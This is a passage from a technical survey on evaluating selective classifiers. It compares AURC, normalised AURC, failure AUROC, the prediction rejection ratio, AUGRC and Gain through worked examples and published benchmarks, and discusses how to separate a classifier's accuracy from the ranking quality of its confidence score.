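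Normalised AURC can exceed 1. If Model B's one error were its most confident prediction, its normalised AURC would be 3.14. The denominator is small for an accurate classifier, so a single badly ranked error can change the result greatly.

For a single classifier, AURC, excess AURC and normalised AURC all rank confidence scores in the same order, because the oracle and random areas do not depend on the confidence score. Cattelan and Silva wanted this property because they were tuning confidence scores to lower the AURC. The score with the best failure AUROC may not have the lowest AURC, so tuning for failure AUROC would be a different optimisation problem.

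Normalising removes most but not all of the dependence on base accuracy. The two hypothetical models, with base accuracies of 60% and 90%, share one distribution of confidence for right predictions and another for wrong ones. Their excess AURCs differ by almost a factor of four (0.081 and 0.022), while their normalised AURCs are 0.26 and 0.23. Across 84 ImageNet classifiers, Cattelan and Silva found that the more accurate ones tended to have lower normalised AURCs, and concluded that better classifiers are better at predicting their own failures. The remaining dependence on base accuracy could account for some of that trend.

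*When should we trust the annotation?* uses the same formula under the name *relative AURC*. Its model ranks candidate molecules for each mass spectrum, and a prediction counts as correct if the true molecule is among the top 1, 5 or 20 candidates. These three criteria give accuracies of 13%, 27% and 48%, so the raw areas would differ greatly regardless of the confidence score.

| Confidence score | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 20 |
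|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the best candidate | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Total uncertainty over the candidates | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Total uncertainty over predicted substructures | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

The probability of the best candidate becomes a poorer guide to which predictions to reject as the standard loosens, which makes sense because it doesn't measure whether the true molecule is in fifth or fifteenth place. The formula's remaining dependence on accuracy is unlikely to explain the rise in normalised AURC, because with the hypothetical models' score distributions, normalised AURC would fall from 0.39 at 13% accuracy to 0.28 at 48%. Uncertainty about which substructures the molecule contains is nearly useless for rejection by any of the three standards.

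### Failure AUROC and the prediction rejection ratio

Failure AUROC needs no reference curves. It is the share of pairs, each with one correct and one wrong prediction, that the score puts in the right order. A worthless score gives 0.5 on average at any base accuracy. Failure AUROC is 0.76 for Model A, 0.44 for Model B and 0.83 for both hypothetical models.

Failure AUROC ignores how many errors the classifier makes. Suppose Model A's ninth most confident prediction had been wrong instead of right. Its base accuracy would fall from 70% to 60%, but its failure AUROC would rise from 0.76 to 0.875, because the new error is easy to detect. Its normalised AURC would also improve, from 0.38 to 0.21. A developer who selected models by either measure could therefore choose the worse classifier. Failure AUROC also requires every prediction to be either right or wrong, and it is undefined for a classifier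 that makes no errors.

The *prediction rejection ratio* also works with errors that come in degrees. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, used it for speech recognition and translation, where an output can be slightly or badly wrong. They sorted the outputs from most to least uncertain, replaced them one at a time with the reference answer, and plotted the average error over the whole test set. With a worthless score, the error falls on average in a straight line to zero. With a perfect score, it falls as fast as possible. The ratio is

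PRR = (area between the random line and the actual curve) / (area between the random line and the oracle curve)

The ratio is 1 for a perfect score, 0 for an uninformative one, and negative for one that tends to rank errors above correct answers. For Model A, the two areas are 0.055 and 0.105, so the ratio is 0.52. For Model B, they are −0.005 and 0.045, so the ratio is −0.11.

Replacing rejected answers with correct ones gives a different area from a retained-accuracy curve. At 30% rejection, Model A's retained accuracy is 6/7, but Malinin and Gales's method also counts the three replaced answers as right, which gives 9/10. Chow plotted the error on this replacement curve, with all inputs in the denominator. Over all rejection rates, the area under the replacement accuracy curve is 0.905 for Model A and 0.945 for Model B, compared with AUARCs of 0.847 and 0.915. A published AUARC and base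 accuracy are therefore not enough to calculate the ratio.

Malinin and Gales state that the ratio is independent of classification performance. The algebra supports this when every answer is right or wrong, because the ratio then reduces to

PRR = 2 · failure AUROC − 1

The two measures therefore contain the same information in that case. This is no longer true with graded errors, where the oracle curve depends on how the errors are distributed. In the speech data, between 55% and 75% of utterances had at most a tenth of their words wrong, while a few had far more. A perfect ranking could remove much of the total error by replacing those few. Translation quality varied more evenly, so even a perfect ranking was not much better than a random one.

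The best ratio was 65.9% on clean speech recordings and 45.8% on English-to-German translation. The lower ratio for translation may reflect how quality was measured rather than worse uncertainty scores. Malinin and Gales used BLEU, which counts words and phrases shared with a reference translation, so a good translation in different words gets a low score. If the system was rightly confident in that translation, the ratio still falls.

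### Generalised risk and the gain score

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, by Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), defines *generalised risk* as the number of accepted errors divided by the total number of inputs. It is the chance that a new input will lead to a silent failure, their term for a wrong answer that the system accepts. They recommend selective risk for describing a system with a fixed threshold. They argue that generalised risk is the right quantity to average when comparing methods over all thresholds, because nobody has yet decided which predictions to accept.

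The area under the generalised risk curve, or AUGRC, is lower for better systems. With right and wrong answers it is

AUGRC = (1 − failure AUROC) · A(0) · (1 − A(0)) + ½ · (1 − A(0))²

The first term is a penalty for pairs in the wrong order, and the second is the area for a perfect ranking. Model A has an AUGRC of 0.050 + 0.045 = 0.095, and Model B has 0.050 + 0.005 = 0.055. The penalties are equal because each model has five pairs in the wrong order. Model B has the lower total because it makes fewer errors, but random rejection would have given it a slightly lower AUGRC of 0.050.

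AUGRC also has a simple meaning. If someone draws two predictions at random, it is the probability that the first is wrong and has the higher confidence. (Traub and colleagues describe it as the probability that both are wrong, or that one is wrong and outranks a right one. That probability is twice the AUGRC.)

The gain score of Yong and Brintrup turns out to use the same area. Their formula, with ordinary accuracy, is

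Gain = [sum of (1 − r) · A(r)] / [sum of (1 − r)] − A(0)

Multiplying A(r) by the coverage gives the number of correct answers kept as a fraction of all inputs. On a large test set, Gain is therefore the error rate minus twice the AUGRC. An uninformative confidence score has an expected Gain of zero, but the largest possible value is A(0) · (1 − A(0)), which is 0.24 at 60% base accuracy and 0.09 at 90%. The relation to AUGRC no longer holds if accuracy is replaced by the geometric mean of accuracies, which Yong and Brintrup prefer for rare anomalies.

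Failure AUROC, the prediction rejection ratio, Gain and AUGRC all rank competing scores in the same order for a single classifier, but they can produce different orders across classifiers. The last two columns of the table show the hypothetical models that rank their predictions equally well.

| Measure | Better value | Model A | Model B | 60% model | 90% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURC | Lower | 0.153 | 0.085 | 0.175 | 0.027 |
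| Excess AURC | Lower | 0.088 | 0.075 | 0.081 | 0.022 |
| Normalised or relative AURC | Lower | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Failure AUROC | Higher | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Prediction rejection ratio | Higher | 0.52 | −0.11 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Gain | Higher | 0.10 | −0.009 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| AUGRC | Lower | 0.095 | 0.055 | 0.120 | 0.020 |

### How much one error counts

Model B is better than random by normalised AURC (0.83, where random is 1) but worse than random by failure AUROC (0.44, where random is 0.5). The results differ because the two measures give different weights to an error at a given place in the ranking.

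An error in position i out of N, counting from the most confident, adds to AURC exactly what it takes away from AUARC:

Weight in AURC = (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/N) / N

The same error adds 1/N to the generalised risk at each of the N − i + 1 points where the system keeps it, because the denominator is always N instead of the number of answers kept. Its weight is therefore

Weight in AUGRC = (N − i + 1) / N²

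(The appendix by Traub and colleagues has N − i − 1 here, which would give the least confident error a negative weight.)

| Position among ten | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.293 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.090 |
| 4 | 0.110 | 0.070 |
| 5 | 0.085 | 0.060 |
| 6 | 0.065 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Average of all ten | 0.100 | 0.055 |

(Adding up these AUGRC weights gives 0.110 for Model A, compared with 0.095 from the formula for a large test set. The difference is the error rate divided by 2N, so it soon becomes negligible.)

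The most confident error counts about 29 times as much as the least confident one in AURC, and ten times as much in AUGRC. Random rejection is equally likely to put an error in any position, so an error's expected weight is the average weight. Model B's error is in fifth place, where its AURC weight of 0.085 is below the average of 0.100, so the model appears better than random. It appears worse than random under AUGRC, because the error's weight is 0.060 and the average is 0.055. Failure AUROC agrees with AUGRC because its penalty also grows by the same amount for each place an error moves up.

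*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* shows that the AURC weights, multiplied by the test set size N, always average exactly 1. AURC is therefore the error rate with some errors counted more than others. On a large test set, an error has above-average weight in AURC if it is among the most confident 37% of predictions, and in AUGRC if it is among the most confident 50%. Errors between the 37% and 50% marks therefore have above-average weight only in AUGRC. In a test set of 10,000, an error on the most confident prediction counts almost ten times the average in AURC. No error can count more than about twice the average in AUGRC.

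The weights can produce large disagreements even when two scores order the same number of pairs correctly. Suppose a classifier makes two errors in ten predictions. One confidence score ranks the errors first and last, and another ranks them fifth and sixth. Both scores have a failure AUROC of 0.5 and the same AUGRC, but their AURCs are 0.303 and 0.149, and their normalised AURCs are 1.61 and 0.70. At 10% rejection, the first score gives a retained accuracy of 89% and the second 78%. The first stays ahead up to 40% rejection, the two are equal at 50%, and beyond that the second is ahead, with no errors among the retained predictions. AURC rates the second score much better, which is right only for a user who rejects more than half the inputs.

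### Five requirements and what they assume

Traub and colleagues propose AUGRC because it meets five requirements for a measure that covers all thresholds:

- It reflects both the accuracy of the classifier and the quality of the ranking.
- It improves whenever one of these improves and the other stays the same.
- It judges a ranking by how many swaps separate it from a perfect one.
- It works with any confidence score, including one computed outside the classifier.
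- It works with losses other than right or wrong, such as those used for unbalanced classes or for labelling each pixel of an image.

The argument for including accuracy in the measure is that the choice of confidence score can also change the classifier. For example, some scores come from running a network many times with random parts switched off, and averaging those runs also changes its answers. Comparing only how the scores rank predictions would leave out any accuracy gained or lost.

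Failure AUROC doesn't meet the first or last requirement; it fails the first because it ignores accuracy. AURC, excess AURC and normalised AURC meet neither the second nor the third, and Traub and colleagues say the same of the area under an accuracy-rejection curve.

The second requirement depends on what counts as a better ranking, which Traub and colleagues judge by failure AUROC. AURC fails by that standard because its value can change while accuracy and failure AUROC stay the same, as in the example with two errors. AURC does improve whenever an error moves down the ranking or becomes a right answer. The third requirement is only that the steps be equal. These objections therefore matter to someone who thinks every misordered pair is equally bad, but they give no independent reason to think so.

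### The benchmark of 13 confidence scores

Traub and colleagues also tested whether the choice matters in practice. They ranked 13 confidence scores on six image data sets, including house numbers, camera-trap photos of wild animals and slides of lymph-node tissue. To reduce the effect of chance, they resampled each test set 500 times and averaged the ranks. The three best scores changed on five of the six data sets when the ranking was based on AUGRC instead of AURC.

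One of the scores comes from DeepGamblers, a training method in which a network learns to abstain when it is uncertain. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, this score ranked eighth by AURC and third by AUGRC. Traub and colleagues compared it with an entropy score computed from repeated runs of a network. The DeepGamblers network had higher accuracy and higher failure AUROC, yet AURC ranked the entropy score higher. The DeepGamblers network made 446 errors, but the four most confident ones produced the peaks in its selective risk up to a coverage of about 27%. The images behind the most confident errors were ambiguous or mislabelled. A few labelling mistakes in the test set can therefore make a classifier's AURC much worse.

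Some of the changes in rank occur because Traub and colleagues chose certain training settings separately for each measure, so the two rankings were not always based on the same networks. When they use identical settings, the same three scores lead by both measures on BREEDS, a set of photographs in 13 broad categories, but the DeepGamblers score on CIFAR-10 still moves from eighth to third.

### The case for AURC's heavier weights

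*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* trains language models with rewards based on the AURC weights, so confident correct answers get the largest rewards and confident wrong answers the largest penalties. It argues for giving confident predictions more weight because they tend to remain accepted as the threshold rises, while the system soon rejects the least confident ones.

Errors at the very top of the ranking, like those of EfficientNet-V2-XL, also remain under a stricter threshold. They have little effect on measures that count every pair equally, such as failure AUROC. Suppose a classifier makes 500 errors on 10,000 inputs, and ten of those errors move from the middle of the ranking to the top. It is now right on at most 90 of its 100 most confident answers. Its failure AUROC falls by only about 0.01, but its AURC rises by about 0.007, which is large given that its AURC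 would be only 0.050 if it ranked its answers at random.

AUGRC amounts to averaging selective risk with more weight on high coverages. It places 75% of its weight on rejection rates below 50% and 36% on rates below 20%, compared with 50% and 20% for AURC. AUGRC is therefore better suited to a clinic that refers a few difficult cases, and AURC to a user who wants a small set of nearly certain answers. If the relevant range of rejection rates is known, an area restricted to that range is better than either. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for this purpose.

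Researchers still use AURC despite their criticism. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, published at a major machine learning conference in 2025, summarises the criticism and then uses AURC to fine-tune classifiers. In 2026, *When should we trust the annotation?* used relative AURC to compare confidence scores, and *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* used AURC as its training target. For the mass spectra, choosing between raw and relative AURC can't change which score performs best on a given task, but switching to AUGRC could.

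### Composite scores that count accuracy twice

In *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, Wang and Chau (2026) average accuracy, calibration and AUARC to get what they call a balanced quality score. This partly counts accuracy twice, because AUARC already depends on it. If a classifier's confidence scores are uninformative, raising its base accuracy by one percentage point also raises its expected AUARC by one point, so two of the three components improve even though the scores rank its predictions no better.

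On photographs labelled by about 50 people each, Wang and Chau's method had a base accuracy of 87.0% and an AUARC of 97.1%. Evidential deep learning, a rival method, had 85.0% and 96.7%. These figures give normalised AURCs of about 0.17 and 0.15, so the rival ranked its predictions at least as well. It still lost points for AUARC in the composite score, in addition to those it lost for accuracy. Its final score was 33.1, compared with 86.0 for Wang and Chau's method. Some of that gap comes from the rival's poorer calibration rather than from counting accuracy twice.

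Another problem with the composite is that a method's score depends on which other methods are in the comparison. Before averaging, Wang and Chau rescale each measure so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, the AUARCs ran from 98.0% to 99.5%, so a method with 99.0% would get about 0.67 for this part. Without the method at 98.0%, the same 99.0% would have been the lowest value and would have got 0. Rescaling can therefore turn a difference of half a percentage point into the full range from 0 to 1.

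Wang and Chau also tried a normalised AUARC in place of the ordinary one, and their method still had the best composite score, so their conclusion doesn't depend on the double counting. Reporting accuracy, calibration and a ranking measure in separate columns would avoid both problems. AUGRC also includes accuracy, so using it would not fix the composite.

### Which measure answers which question

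| Question | Measure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| How often is an accepted answer wrong, averaged equally over all coverages? | AURC, or 1 − AUARC | Base accuracy and a few confident errors can dominate it |
| How far is this classifier's AURC from the best its accuracy allows? | Excess AURC | The value for a worthless score changes with base accuracy |
| What share of the possible improvement in AURC has the score missed? | Normalised or relative AURC | It is sensitive to confident errors, especially for accurate classifiers |
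| How often does a right answer have higher confidence than a wrong one? | Failure AUROC | It ignores the number of errors |
| How well does the score find the worst outputs when errors come in degrees? | Prediction rejection ratio | Values for different kinds of error are not comparable |
| How much does rejection raise accuracy, counting low rejection rates most? | Gain | Its maximum changes with base accuracy |
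| How often does an input lead to an accepted wrong answer, averaged over all coverages? | AUGRC | A more accurate classifier can win with a worse ranking |

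## Comparing models without confusing the classifier with its confidence score

Two accuracy-rejection curves may differ because one classifier makes fewer errors, because one confidence score ranks the errors better, or because someone tuned only one of the scores. Normalised measures remove only part of the effect of base accuracy, but an evaluator who has the models' raw outputs can separate these causes by experiment.

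EfficientNet-V2-XL shows how easily these causes get mixed up. Of the 523 ImageNet classifiers that Galil and colleagues tested, this network had the lowest failure AUROC, and it did not exceed 95% accuracy at any coverage. Cattelan and Silva, who studied 84 ImageNet classifiers, kept the network's predictions and replaced only the confidence score. The network then reached 98% accuracy at 55.3% coverage, so its failure to exceed 95% had come entirely from the original score.

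### Changing one thing at a time

Three comparisons separate the causes:

1. Hold the predictions fixed and vary the score. Save the classifier's raw class scores on the test inputs and compute every candidate confidence score from them. All the curves then start at the same A(0), so any difference between them comes from the ranking.
2. Give every classifier the same tuned score. Choose one formula and tune it separately for each classifier, using the same held-out inputs, the same objective and the same number of settings. The differences that remain come from the classifiers, including how much information their outputs contain about their own errors.
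3. Compare whole systems. Let each classifier use the best score available to it, and compare retained accuracy at the rejection rates that matter to the user, together with the cost of running each system.

A table with a row for each classifier and a column for each confidence score is a good start. The predictions stay the same across a row, and the formula for the score stays the same down a column.

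*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) presents a software package for estimating uncertainty, along with a large benchmark. An appendix scores eight methods in this way on ImageNet, each of which averages several predictions per image. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of independently trained networks, while the members of a sub-ensemble share most of their layers. The Bayesian network and the Laplace approximation average over plausible values of the network's weights, and dropout averages runs with random parts of the network switched off. The table gives the AURC of these five methods in percent, where lower is better.

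| Method | Entropy | 1 − the largest p | 1 − Σp² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 6.55 | 6.76 | 6.49 |
| Bayesian network | 7.02 | 8.00 | 7.05 |
| Dropout | 7.95 | 8.50 | 7.93 |
| Laplace approximation | 8.43 | 7.77 | 7.89 |
| Sub-ensemble | 9.80 | 7.52 | 7.71 |

Replacing entropy with top-class probability lowers the sub-ensemble's AURC by almost a quarter without changing any predictions. The sub-ensemble ranks seventh of the eight methods with entropy and second with top-class probability. Someone who saw only the entropy column might conclude that sub-ensembles are poor selective classifiers.

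Hofman and colleagues describe the three scores as nearly interchangeable for selective prediction, which fits most of their CIFAR-10 results but not their ImageNet results. Top-class probability would give the best accuracy-rejection curve if the class probabilities were accurate, but it is best in only three of the eight ImageNet rows and clearly worst for the Bayesian network. Evaluators therefore have to test the scores on real networks.

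### A comparison with the predictions held fixed

Researchers who propose a new way of representing uncertainty often train a new kind of network for it, so a better accuracy-rejection curve could be due to either the representation or the network. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, avoided this ambiguity by building two representations from the same outputs.

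Wang and colleagues began with models that produce several sets of class probabilities for each input, such as an ensemble of five networks. They used the average of these sets to predict the label, and computed three uncertainty scores from each of two representations of the sets. The first representation treats the sets as equally likely guesses. The second keeps only the lowest and highest probability for each class and allows any distribution within those limits.

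The second representation discards how the probabilities are distributed within their range. Suppose five networks give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 on one input, and 0.5, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9 on another. Both ranges run from 0.5 to 0.9, so a score based on the range's width is 0.4 for both. A score that adds up the distances from the median is 0.4 for the first input and 0.8 for the second, because the networks disagree more about the second.

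Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with six kinds of model, training each ten times. For every pair of scores and every kind of model, they tested whether one score had a consistently higher AUARC across the ten runs. A significant win counted as +1 and a significant loss as −1, so a score that beat its five rivals on all six kinds of model would have a total of +30. These are the results for CIFAR-10:

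| Uncertainty score | Representation | Mean AUARC | Net wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance | Equally likely guesses | 0.9823 | +28 |
| Generalized Hartley | Range for each class | 0.9822 | +20 |
| Maximum mean imprecision | Range for each class | 0.9819 | +6 |
| Label-wise variance | Equally likely guesses | 0.9815 | −6 |
| Mutual information | Equally likely guesses | 0.9807 | −18 |
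| Entropy difference | Range for each class | 0.9764 | −30 |

The best scores from the two representations differ by 0.0001, while scores from the same representation differ by up to 0.0058. The formula that turns the representation into a number therefore mattered much more than the choice of representation.

Holding the predictions fixed also makes small differences easier to detect. The areas vary by about 0.005 across models and runs, which is more than most of the gaps in the table. When a run produces a more accurate classifier, the areas rise for all six scores, so comparing two scores within each run cancels this shared variation. This is how the entropy difference could do worse in every comparison even though its average area was only 0.006 below the best.

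The study is a good example of how to compare scores, but its choice of scores limits what it can show about rejection. All six measure only the model's lack of knowledge, which is just one cause of errors. None of them is top-class probability, so the results don't show whether either representation improves on that simpler score.

### The same tuned score for every classifier

Galil and colleagues used top-class probability as the confidence score for all 523 classifiers. They found that a group of vision transformers ranked their errors best and that the EfficientNet-V2 family did badly. They also compared pairs of networks that differed in only one part of their training. *Knowledge distillation*, in which a network learns to imitate another network's outputs, almost always improved failure AUROC, often even when the imitated network's own failure AUROC was poor.

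A comparison can be unfair even when every classifier's confidence is computed with the same formula, because the formula may suit some networks better than others. The vision transformers could be better at telling easy images from hard ones, or their training could simply produce top-class probabilities that rank the images better. Tuning the confidence score for each classifier helps distinguish these two explanations.

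Temperature scaling is the most common way to tune class probabilities, but it can reorder predictions only in a limited way. At a temperature near zero, the ranking by top-class probability depends only on the gap between the two highest raw scores. At a very high temperature, it depends on how far the highest raw score is above the average. The earlier example had one input with raw scores of 3, 2 and −10 and another with 3, 1 and 1. The second input ranks higher at low temperatures because its gap is larger (2 against 1), but the first overtakes it as the temperature rises because its highest score is further above the average (4.67 against 1.33).

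Rabanser and Papernot saw little benefit from temperature scaling, but Galil and colleagues found that it consistently and greatly improved failure AUROC. In the *probly* benchmark, it lowered the ImageNet network's AUARC from 0.927 to 0.914.

Galil and colleagues also found that the networks that improved tended to have a fitted temperature below 1, which makes the probabilities more extreme, while those with a temperature above 1 tended to get worse. The effect therefore depends on how the network was trained, which may explain part of the disagreement. The usual fitting procedure also chooses the temperature that minimises log loss, which may not give the best ranking.

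Cattelan and Silva tuned a different score, and tuned it for selective classification. They divided each input's highest raw score by a measure of the overall size of its raw scores z:

score = largest z / (|z₁|ᵖ + |z₂|ᵖ + … + |z_K|ᵖ)^(1/p)

K is the number of classes, and the evaluator chooses the power p on held-out data. Dividing all of an input's raw scores by the same positive number doesn't change which is highest, so the label stays the same. But the order of the inputs by confidence can change a great deal. For example, if one input has raw scores of 6, 3 and −9 and another has 2, −1 and −1, the first has the higher top-class probability, 0.95 against 0.91. With p = 2, their new scores are 0.53 and 0.82, so their order reverses. The first input's high probability came mainly from the large size of its raw scores, and the division removes the effect of that size.

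This improved the ranking for 58 of the 84 classifiers. For the others, it is sensible to keep top-class probability. An evaluator who tunes the score should always include that default among the options, so that tuning doesn't harm a network whose score already works well.

After tuning, a classifier's selective performance depended almost entirely on its base accuracy. This is partly because AURC falls as accuracy rises, even when the confidence score ranks predictions equally well. The more informative result is that classifiers with similar accuracy had similar curves, which would not have happened if some architectures' confidence scores had been much better than others' at separating correct predictions from errors.

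This casts doubt on the idea that some architectures are inherently good or bad at estimating uncertainty. Galil and colleagues did find that model families kept roughly the same order after temperature scaling, although the worst families closed most of their gap to the middle ones. But temperature scaling is a weaker fix than the one Cattelan and Silva used. However, Cattelan and Silva tested only 84 classifiers, so some real differences between architectures may remain among the 523 that Galil and colleagues tested.

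Some confidence scores rank errors poorly because of ordinary training choices. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) examine label smoothing, a common technique that gives the correct class slightly less than full weight during training and spreads the rest over all the classes. It tends to raise test accuracy but can make the network worse at rejecting its errors. In the *probly* benchmark, a network trained with label smoothing had an AUARC of 0.905, compared with 0.927 for the ordinary network. A developer who compared the two by their default curves might discard the smoothed network, even if it predicted more accurately and only needed a different confidence score.

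### Methods that change the classifier and the score together

Some methods train a network to reject, which changes its predictions as well as its confidence. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) mixes the network's own predictions into the training labels and adds an extra class for abstaining. It reports error rates up to 50% lower than other methods at the same coverage. On CIFAR-10 at 90% coverage, its error rate was 1.93%, against 2.89% for an ordinary network that rejected by top-class probability. But it already had a lower error rate at full coverage, 6.05% against 6.79%.

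Converting the percentages to counts per 10,000 images shows where the advantage came from. The same comparison includes DeepGamblers.

| Method | Errors before rejection | Errors among the 1,000 rejected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-adaptive training | 605 | 431 | 174 |
| DeepGamblers | 612 | 415 | 197 |
| Ordinary network | 679 | 419 | 260 |

After rejection, self-adaptive training leaves 86 fewer errors than the ordinary network. It made 74 fewer errors before rejection, and rejection removed 12 more errors than it did for the ordinary network. DeepGamblers leaves 63 fewer errors than the ordinary network, although rejection removed slightly fewer, so its whole advantage comes from making fewer errors before rejection.

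These counts somewhat understate the contribution of the confidence scores. A classifier with fewer errors has fewer to catch, and self-adaptive training caught 71% of its errors while the ordinary network caught 62%. A cleaner test is to keep the specially trained network and replace its rejection score with top-class probability. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) compares 18 methods and includes several such pairs. On one data set, the error rates were:

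| Network and score | 99% coverage | 95% | 90% | 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-adaptive training, own score | 13.3% | 12.4% | 11.8% | 10.1% |
| Self-adaptive training, top-class probability | 13.6% | 12.5% | 12.1% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble, own score | 14.5% | 15.1% | 15.6% | 16.5% |
| Ensemble, top-class probability | 14.0% | 13.4% | 11.2% | 8.4% |
| Ordinary network, top-class probability | 13.7% | 11.7% | 10.3% | 9.2% |

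Each figure has a margin of roughly 1.5 percentage points, so the two scores for self-adaptive training are practically tied. On this data set, the special rejection score added little to the class probabilities, and the ordinary network did about as well. The choice of score mattered much more for the ensemble. It became slightly less accurate as it rejected more using its own score, but with top-class probability it had about half as many errors at 85% coverage.

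Ensembles can improve an accuracy-rejection curve in two ways. Averaging the predictions of several networks usually corrects some errors, which raises base accuracy. It also lowers confidence where the networks disagree. Suppose all five networks in an ensemble give the predicted class a probability of 0.8 on one image. On another, three give it 0.95 and two give it 0.05. Any of those three alone would be more confident about the second image than the first, but the ensemble's average for the second is only 0.59, so the ensemble would reject it first.

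To measure only how much an ensemble improves the ranking of predictions by confidence, an evaluator can keep one network's labels and score each label by the average probability that all the networks give it. In a test of this kind, the pairs of networks in *Asymmetric Duos* gained mostly from better ranking. That may not hold for larger ensembles of equally good networks, where averaging can correct more errors.

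Galil and colleagues' test of dropout has a similar ambiguity. They averaged 30 runs of each network and ranked the results by entropy, then compared this with a single run ranked by top-class probability. Dropout did consistently worse. But the dropout method combined averaging, dropout itself and a different score, so the test doesn't show which of them caused the worse results.

### What separates a curve from the oracle curve

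Rabanser and Papernot approach the problem from theory. They ask why a classifier's curve lies below the oracle curve, and propose an upper limit on the gap at each coverage with five terms:

- *Noise* is the error rate that even the best possible classifier would have on the accepted inputs, because the labels are partly unpredictable.
- *Approximation error* reflects how far the actual classifier falls short of the best possible one.
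- *Ranking error* is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs. It compares the classifier's accuracy on the inputs it is most likely to get right with its accuracy on the same number of inputs that the score selects.
- *Sampling error* comes from the limited size of the test set, and halves when the test set becomes four times as large.
- *Residual error* covers imperfect training and differences between the training data and the data in use.

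Ranking error is the part that a better confidence score could remove without changing the predictions. The oracle curve sets a stricter standard, because reaching it would require a score that identifies every error. If a prediction has a 90% chance of being right given everything in the input, no score can identify in advance whether it will be one of the 10% that are wrong.

A simpler calculation divides the gap exactly, leaving aside sampling error:

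gap = (oracle accuracy − best achievable accuracy) + (best achievable accuracy − actual accuracy)

"Best achievable" means that the system accepts the inputs on which this classifier is most likely to be right. Suppose a classifier has a 95% chance of being right on each input in the easier half and a 65% chance on each input in the harder half. Its base accuracy is 80%, so at 50% coverage the oracle curve is at 100%. The best achievable accuracy at that coverage is 95%. If the confidence score selects four easy inputs for every hard one, the actual accuracy is 89%. That is 11 percentage points below the oracle, and a better score could close six of them.

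The five terms are meant to add up to at least the size of the gap, and may add up to much more, so an evaluator can't read each term as a share of the gap. The approximation term for two classes is also wrong, because it is zero whenever the classifier predicts class 1, even when that is a bad prediction. Suppose each input has a 40% chance of belonging to class 1, and the classifier always answers 1. At 40% coverage, the oracle accuracy is 100% and the actual accuracy is 40%, a gap of 60 points. The noise term is 40 points and the approximation and ranking terms are zero, so the upper bound is too low. Defining approximation error as how far the classifier's chance of being right falls below that of the best possible classifier adds the missing 20 points.

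The experiments support the idea that several causes contribute. Rabanser and Papernot first used artificial data shaped like two interlocking crescents, whose difficulty they could control. Adding noise made the crescents overlap and lowered the curves. A model limited to a straight boundary was further from its oracle curve than a small neural network that could draw a curved one. Among three networks of different sizes tested on real photographs, the larger ones came closer to the oracle. Curves were also lower for images that human labellers disagreed about.

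The area of the gap is excess AURC, which depends on base accuracy as well as on how well the confidence score ranks errors. We therefore can't tell from the comparison of network sizes whether the larger networks ranked their errors better or just made fewer.

The same caution applies to Rabanser and Papernot's comparison of confidence scores. Temperature scaling does not change the predictions, so its small effect comes from ranking alone. The five-network ensemble had the smallest gaps, but it also changed the predictions. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the terms interact and that training methods such as self-adaptive training affect both accuracy and ranking.

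They also suggest a test that holds the classifier's predictions fixed. A developer trains a second model on the classifier's internal features to predict whether the classifier is right on each input. If the second model detects errors better than the confidence score does, the score leaves out useful information and could be improved. If it does no better, the test is inconclusive, because the remaining errors may be unpredictable or the second model may be too weak to find the pattern.

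### Comparing whole systems

A hospital choosing between two finished systems may not care about separating the classifier from its confidence score. Its patients are affected by the predictions it accepts, and an error does the same harm whether it comes from the classifier or the confidence score. On this view, measures that combine accuracy and ranking are the right ones. Separating the two could even mislead the hospital, since a normalised measure can favour the worse classifier.

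For choosing a system, this argument is correct. Galil and colleagues likewise say that the right measure depends on the use.

The main benchmark in *probly* makes this kind of comparison, ranking 23 methods on ImageNet by AUARC, mostly with the uncertainty score that each method's inventors recommended. The single ordinary network is highly competitive, with an area of 0.927 that only six methods exceed. The deep ensemble has the highest area, 0.935, and the lowest is 0.860.

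These results can help someone choose a method to use as published. They don't show which methods estimate uncertainty best, because the tables give the areas without the base accuracies. If the single network's base accuracy is 80%, an ensemble with a base accuracy of about 81.8% and the same normalised AURC would have an area of 0.935, so a modest gain in accuracy could explain the ensemble's entire lead.

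The benchmark's results on active learning, where a model chooses which examples people should label next, show why base accuracy matters. Hofman and colleagues included a control in which each method received randomly chosen examples. The ensembles did well on CIFAR-10 even then, and they concluded that the ensembles' advantage came mainly from being stronger predictors. The selective prediction tables have no matching control, but reporting each method's base accuracy would supply one, because it equals the expected area under the accuracy-rejection curve when examples are rejected at random.

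A low area can also be due to either the classifier or its confidence score. With entropy as the score, the sub-ensemble has an area of 0.902, well below the ordinary network's. With top-class probability, its area is 0.925, almost the same as the ordinary network's. A developer who rejected sub-ensembles based on the main table would be doing so because of a default setting that can be changed in one line of code.

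The main weakness in the case for comparing only whole systems is that a comparison of untuned systems may exclude the one that would have been best after a few minutes' work. Retraining a classifier takes a lot of time and compute, but changing its confidence score usually doesn't. For a user who needs 98% accuracy, EfficientNet-V2-XL is unusable with one confidence score, but with another it can classify more than half the images.

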